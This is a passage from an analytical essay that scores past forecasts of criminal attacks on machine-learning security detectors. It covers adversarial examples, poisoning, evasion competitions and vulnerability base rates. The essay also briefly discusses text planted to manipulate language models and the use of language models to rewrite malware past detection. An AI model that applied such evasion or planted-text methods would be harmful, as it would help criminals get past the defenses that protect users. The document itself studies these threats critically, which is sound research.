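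If the forecasts had simply been early, attackers should by now also be computing changes to evade the older classifiers, which vendors still use. There is little evidence that they are. The planted text therefore better fits the second reading, that attackers adopted a different attack because vendors had added a different kind of detector.

Rewriting malware with language models could still lead to attacks closer to the original forecasts. A model that rewrites and retests malware could replace the costly specialist in the earlier example, and an attacker wouldn't have to understand machine learning to use it. But it would also make ordinary repacking cheaper, and it can produce training data for the vendor, as Unit 42's did. Criminals would adopt optimized rewriting only if it got noticeably more files past detection than a plain rewrite, and nobody has published that comparison for attacks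 on real victims.

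## What the forecasts show about predicting from academic attack papers

The last deadline in the forecasts passed at the end of 2022, so they can be scored. The narrow count in the table includes only optimized attacks, and the broad count adds model-aware manual attacks. "Not met" means the deadline passed without a publicly known case that satisfied the forecast. Evidence of an attack that nobody noticed at the time could still change that verdict.

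| Forecast | Narrow count | Broad count | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee: attackers step up efforts against defenders' models in 2018 | Not met | Impossible to resolve | No known optimized attack that year. Spammers tried to poison Gmail's filter, but McAfee gave no starting figure |
| McAfee: researchers expose an attack driven by machine learning in 2018 | Not met | Not met | No known case against a detector, and handmade changes don't involve machine learning |
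| Trend Micro: attackers use machine learning and blockchain to expand evasion in 2018 | Impossible to resolve | Impossible to resolve | Covers evasion of any defense, with no starting figure |
| Siva Kumar and Anderson: 2018 won't necessarily bring evidence of sophisticated attacks on malware models | Met | Met | No such evidence is known |
| Symantec: fragility of some AI becomes a growing concern in 2019 | Impossible to resolve | Impossible to resolve | People can worry without any attack |
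| Fortinet: criminals will be able to train security devices to ignore things | Impossible to resolve | Impossible to resolve | No deadline, and criminals may have an ability they never use |
| Trend Micro: criminals do more to blend in during 2019 | Impossible to resolve | Impossible to resolve | Concerns generic evasion, which neither count includes |
| Cearley: 30% of all cyberattacks by 2022 | Not met | Impossible to resolve | Somebody would have noticed that many optimized attacks, but nobody counted the handmade ones |
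| Gartner's e-book: 30% of all AI cyberattacks through 2022 | Impossible to resolve | Impossible to resolve | No definition of the attacks to count |

Charles Clancy's remark that AI isn't the first avenue for attackers is not in the table because he was describing the present.

On the narrow count, one forecast came true, three failed and five are impossible to resolve. On the broad count, two of the failures also become impossible to resolve, which leaves one forecast that came true, one that failed and seven that can't be resolved. Siva Kumar and Anderson did best, but they also took the least risk, since a forecast that something won't "necessarily" happen can hardly fail.

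Cearley's 30% was probably too high on the broad count as well. In July 2022, the phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied analyzed hundreds of thousands of pages and set 9,174 aside as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. At that rate, all 9,174 would have included about 200, or at most 0.1% of the pages analyzed. The share among actual attacks must be higher, because many of the analyzed pages were presumably harmless and because pages that fooled the detector completely were not set aside. But these corrections would have to be very large to raise the share to 30%, and phishing pages are only one kind of attack.

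### Why nobody can check Gartner's 30 percent

To check a percentage, one needs two counts, and Gartner's e-book defines neither. Suppose that in some invented year, attackers manipulated a model by poisoning, theft or adversarial samples 1,000 times, and used AI themselves in 50 of those attacks. They also attacked AI systems 500 times in other ways, for example by stealing passwords, and used AI in 9,950 attacks on ordinary targets. The share then depends on what an "AI cyberattack" is:

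| Meaning of "AI cyberattack" | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on an AI system | 1,000 ÷ 1,500 | 67% |
| An attack that uses AI | 50 ÷ 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Either of these | 1,000 ÷ 11,450 | 9% |

For the same events, the forecast is much too low on the first reading and much too high on the other two. The result also depends on the unit counted, since the million phishing emails with hidden text that Barracuda found in 2026 could count as a million attacks or as a single campaign.

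Even with a definition, checking the forecast would have required a count, and Microsoft gave none when it repeated the forecast in 2020. Apruzzese and colleagues also quote the forecast but leave out the word "AI", and that omission makes the forecast much easier to prove wrong.

### From "possible" to "used"

An attack paper shows how often someone with a given kind of access can make a particular model fail. This helps an engineer decide whether to rely on that model, but it doesn't show that anyone outside the laboratory will attempt the attack.

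In July 2022 Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of Sophos AI, explained on Twitter why adversarial examples weren't a first priority for his team. Battista Biggio, a well-known researcher in the field, defended the academic work. According to the transcript in Apruzzese and colleagues, Biggio wrote that his group had never thought of getting past a real antivirus product, which they knew was more complicated, and only wanted to show that some designs, such as deep learning on a program's raw bytes, were much less secure than others.

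For a forecast of criminal use to come true, criminals must also have a motive to fool this kind of model and the access that the paper assumes. They must gain more from the attack than from their present methods, and unless they are experts, somebody has to package it as a tool.

Motive is the easiest condition to meet for a malware detector, but much of the research on adversarial examples was not about security. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, a talk he gave while at Google, Carlini recalls that one early line of work studied only how well models generalize to new data. A parallel line considered security. Anyone who counts papers from both lines as warnings about criminals will overestimate the threat.

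Grosse and colleagues found that the access assumptions behind all six attack types they studied hold for some companies. But attack papers tend to assume too much access. Most published poisoning attacks, for example, need more than 1% of the training data, and a company may expose no more than that to outsiders.

Many of the attacks offer too little gain over existing methods. In a 2020 competition, entrants had to get 50 malware samples past a set of machine-learning detectors. The winners used a simple, well-known technique, embedding each sample in another program. All 50 got past every detector, so a more elaborate attack could not have scored higher. The detectors included the winning defense, which had stopped 77% of the malware that entrants submitted.

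An attack also has to keep working after the vendor notices it. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos bet in the same Twitter discussion that if criminals used most published attacks at scale, Sophos would block the attacks "within a few hours" and force the criminals to rewrite their software. Berlin was judging his own company's product, but his claim is consistent with the earlier example in which retraining made a $4,000 evasion unprofitable.

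About half of the conference papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed came with public code. That code usually runs an experiment on a research dataset, so a criminal would need to adapt it to produce working files.

If each condition has some chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of use is the product:

*P(use) = P(motive) × P(access) × P(gain) × P(tool)*

Multiplying invented values of 90%, 50%, 30% and 50% gives about 7%, even though none of them is very low. This method is easy to abuse, because multiplying enough numbers below one will make anything look unlikely. The conditions also affect one another. A good tool makes an attack easier, which raises the chance that the attack is worth using. Planted text for language models meets the conditions unusually well, because anybody can copy a comment.

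### What the papers studied

The conference review by Apruzzese and colleagues covered 1,549 papers, of which 88 were on adversarial machine learning:

| Year | All papers | On adversarial machine learning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 435 | 23 | 5.3% |
| 2020 | 470 | 24 | 5.1% |
| 2021 | 644 | 41 | 6.4% |

The number of papers on the subject rose by 78% in two years, but the conferences grew by 48%, so most of the rise reflects larger conferences.

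All but 10 of the 88 papers considered only deep learning, although commercial security products also use simpler models such as decision trees. In 63% of the papers, the experiments used images. Only about 5%, or roughly four papers, tested malware, phishing or intrusion detection. A forecaster who used these papers to predict what malware authors would do next was therefore relying mostly on experiments with images.

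Only three papers gave the cost of an attack in money. In one, researchers fooled an object detector with light from a projector, and the cheapest projectors cost a few hundred dollars. In the other two, researchers calculated that querying a commercial service would cost a few dollars. None of the three included people's time. In the earlier example of the $10,000 malware campaign, the specialist's labor was the entire cost of the new method.

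Researchers more often measure an attack's effort by the number of queries, which can be misleading. In the 2021 phishing competition, the fourth-placed team used 9,982 queries, about 31 times as many as the winners, but probably automated most of the work. A criminal might well prefer that to the winners' approach, which depended on expertise and took until the last of the competition's 42 days. Carlini and two co-authors also call the total number of queries a flawed measure in *Evading black-box classifiers without breaking eggs* (2024), because most security systems are designed to filter out bad inputs. An attacker who sends thousands of malicious files to such a system may lose his account long before he finishes.

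Meanwhile, the literature kept growing. When Carlini (2018) last updated his reading list, in November 2019, it linked to an unfiltered collection of "1000+" papers on adversarial examples. The collection had grown to 13,697 entries by September 2025, when updates stopped, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, put the wider field at more than 2,300 papers over the previous six years. Over the whole period, nobody publicly confirmed a criminal's optimized attack on a security detector, so growth in known attacks of this kind can't explain the growth in papers.

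The literature is also a poor record of real attacks. Raff and colleagues note that a 2022 survey of poisoning research marked no attack as having happened in real life. Bursztein had described the attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter four years earlier, but he published his account online, and such surveys mostly cover conference papers.

### A base rate from software vulnerabilities

A forecaster in 2018 could have started from how often attackers use other published weaknesses. Researchers and companies publish tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a year, and estimates of the percentage known to have been exploited are generally in the single digits. The calculation below uses 5% as a round figure, with 1% and 10% to test how much the result depends on that choice.

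The share of flaws found to be exploited depends on how people look for exploitation. Security companies place sensors on customers' networks and set up decoy computers, then compare the traffic with patterns from known exploits. A sensor can detect exploitation of a flaw only if somebody has written a pattern for it, and it may count a failed attempt or a researcher's scan as exploitation. Other evidence comes from investigators who clean up after break-ins. Catalogues that require firm evidence for each entry give a much lower share than sensors do.

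Suppose the forecaster had collected 20 published techniques for attacking security detectors. If each had a 5% chance of ever turning up in a real attack, he should have expected one of the 20 to do so. If the techniques were independent, the chance of seeing at least one would have been:

*1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%*

If criminals have an independent 1% chance of using each of 20 techniques, the chance that they use at least one is 18%. At 10% each, it is 88%. But the techniques share the same obstacles, and if criminals don't need one, they probably don't need the others. The chance that they use none is therefore higher than this calculation implies.

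The resulting forecast would have been roughly that criminals may eventually use one or two of these techniques, but probably not any particular one. This is much weaker than McAfee's prediction for 2018, partly because the 5% has no one-year deadline. It is also a different kind of claim from Cearley's, because a vulnerability counts as exploited after a single known case, whereas a technique used in 30% of all cyberattacks would have to be one of the most common in the world. To predict use on that scale, the forecaster would have needed a separate argument for why criminals would switch to it from stolen passwords and packed malware.

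Trend Micro used roughly this reasoning in its 99.99% forecast about known software flaws. It started from what attackers were already doing and assumed they would mostly continue.

The comparison with vulnerabilities fails in several ways, some of which make the estimate too low and others too high. Many published vulnerabilities are in obscure programs that nobody wants to attack, while every malware author has to deal with detectors. An attack paper usually describes a method that has worked at least in a laboratory, which many vulnerability reports do not. An attack technique might also work on many products, while a vulnerability is specific to particular ones. These three differences suggest that 5% is too low for attack papers.

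On the other hand, a vulnerability can give attackers something they didn't have before, such as control of a server, while a new evasion technique only improves their chances of doing something they can often do already. This difference suggests that 5% is too high. Evasion is also harder to observe, because a sensor can recognize a known exploit by its pattern, but no such pattern identifies a file as the output of an evasion technique. Criminals could therefore use attack papers at the same rate as vulnerabilities and still appear to use them less. A forecaster should start from 5% and adjust it, and could reasonably end up several times higher or lower.

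### Do incentives explain the forecasts?

One plausible explanation for the forecasts is that the people who made them benefited from alarm, though the evidence for this is fairly thin. Vendors sell protection, analysts sell advice about future threats, and researchers need to publish.

Six of the nine forecasts came from companies that sell security products, but their predictions differed. Siva Kumar and Anderson made the most cautious forecast of the nine, even though they worked on attacks against machine learning and so had a professional interest in making the subject look urgent.

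The format of the publication may influence analysts' forecasts more than any wish to alarm. Gartner defines a strategic trend as one with "substantial disruptive potential" that is beginning to spread more widely, or one that is growing fast and will reach tipping points within five years. A technique that researchers study but criminals don't use doesn't qualify. Gartner's analysts had therefore committed to expecting growth when they put AI security on the list, and a forecast of 1% would have looked odd.

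The evidence about researchers is more direct. In the conference review, 64 of the 88 papers were mainly about attacks and 24 about defenses. Apruzzese and colleagues say that people in the field typically consider attack papers more novel. They also complain that reviewers may reject a defense paper because it assumes an attacker without perfect knowledge. If so, researchers have a reason to study attackers stronger than most real ones. But there is also a respectable security argument for studying them, since a defense shouldn't depend on the attacker's ignorance.

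Researchers and companies may also have reinforced each other's concerns. The share of papers about poisoning rose in 2021, and Apruzzese and colleagues conjecture that this was because Microsoft's 2020 survey had shown that companies were particularly worried about it. The survey did not measure attacks, so if the conjecture is right, some of the later papers were a response to worry, and a forecaster could easily have mistaken the rise in papers for independent evidence of a threat.

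Skeptics have incentives too. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, for example, presents the lack of real gradient attacks as a reason to prefer its own lightweight defense over resource-intensive ones. A proper test of the hypothesis would compare forecasts by people who gain from alarm with forecasts by people who don't, and nine forecasts are too few for that.

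### Whether the warnings prevented the attacks

Supporters of the forecasts could argue that the warnings helped prevent the attacks. Companies might have read them and strengthened their models, and criminals might then have given up or never tried. In that case, the forecasts would have been useful even though they later looked wrong.

For this to be true, companies must have acted on the warnings, and most apparently did not. Raff and colleagues report that only six of the 28 organizations in Microsoft's 2020 survey were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Apruzzese and colleagues summarize later surveys of developers, which had similar results. In one from 2021, many developers admitted they had never thought about securing their models.

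However, most of these organizations didn't make security products. Anderson says that machine-learning models get little security consideration, but he excludes "full-scale security products" from that statement. Microsoft hardened its own products with the monotonic models, and Google hardened Gmail's file router. The reply is therefore stronger for detectors than the surveys suggest.

Defenses alone don't easily explain why criminals rarely used these attacks. Robustness to adversarial examples was not a first priority at Sophos, so if only defenses were holding criminals back, Sophos should have been an attractive target. Berlin instead described a large number of more common attacks that already got past detection. A working defense also tends to leave evidence of failed attempts, unless it deters attackers completely. The clean features that Microsoft saw in malware are not clear evidence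 of such attempts, because nothing shows that criminals had computed them.

A weaker version of the reply seems more likely to be right. Ordinary precautions, such as hiding a model's scores or limiting who can query it, also make optimized attacks harder. Anderson describes a Microsoft red-team exercise in which access controls and permissions turned out to be the most important protection for systems that use machine learning. Companies would have had most of these controls even without forecasts of adversarial attacks.

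### Right but early, and the limits of one case

A forecast with a deadline is wrong if the deadline passes without the predicted attacks, but the reasoning behind it may still be sound. Years without those attacks count more against that reasoning if the forecaster expected the attacks soon.

Compare two people in 2018. One thinks there is a 20% chance each year of a publicly confirmed optimized attack by criminals on a security detector, and the other thinks it is 5%. No such case came to light in the eight years from 2018 to 2025. The probability of that is:

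*at 20% a year: 0.80⁸ = 17%*

*at 5% a year: 0.95⁸ = 66%*

A reader who found the two people equally credible in 2018 should now give the first a weight of 17 ÷ (17 + 66), or about 20%. If only half of all such attacks ever became public, the yearly chances of seeing one would fall to 10% and 2.5%, and the first person's weight would be about 35%. So the record counts against anyone who expected these attacks soon, as McAfee's forecast for 2018 did, though less so if many go unseen. It hardly counts against someone who thought they would be rare and might take decades to appear.

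A forecast was early only if the event it predicted happened later. The planted text of 2025 and 2026 is a different attack from the one McAfee described, so it doesn't show that McAfee's forecast was early. Forecasters who want credit for being early should set a deadline in advance and define what would count as the event.

The most serious limit on any lesson from these forecasts is that they cover a single episode. The nine forecasts aren't independent tests, because the people who made them drew on much the same research, and two are versions of one Gartner sentence. The episode is also interesting partly because the expected attacks didn't arrive, so it is a poor sample of attack research in general. Attackers do use some published software vulnerabilities, sometimes causing very expensive damage, so installing patches is worthwhile even though most flaws are never exploited.

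A fairer test would start with all the attack papers published in several fields in one year, before anyone knew which attacks criminals would adopt. Researchers would then follow the attacks for a decade and check whether access, cost and available tools predicted which ones criminals used.
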